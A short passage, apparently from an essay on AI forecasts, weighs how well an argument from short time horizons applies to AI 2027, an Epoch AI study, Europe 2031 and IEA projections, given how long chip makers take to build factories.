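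The argument from short horizons is convincing for AI 2027, which ends less than three years after its publication. It is weaker for Epoch AI's study, which projects six years ahead, and for Europe 2031, whose alternative ending depends on decisions in 2026 and data centres in 2030 and 2031. It fails for the IEA's cases, which run to 2035, because chip makers would have time to build new factories and then find they had built too many.
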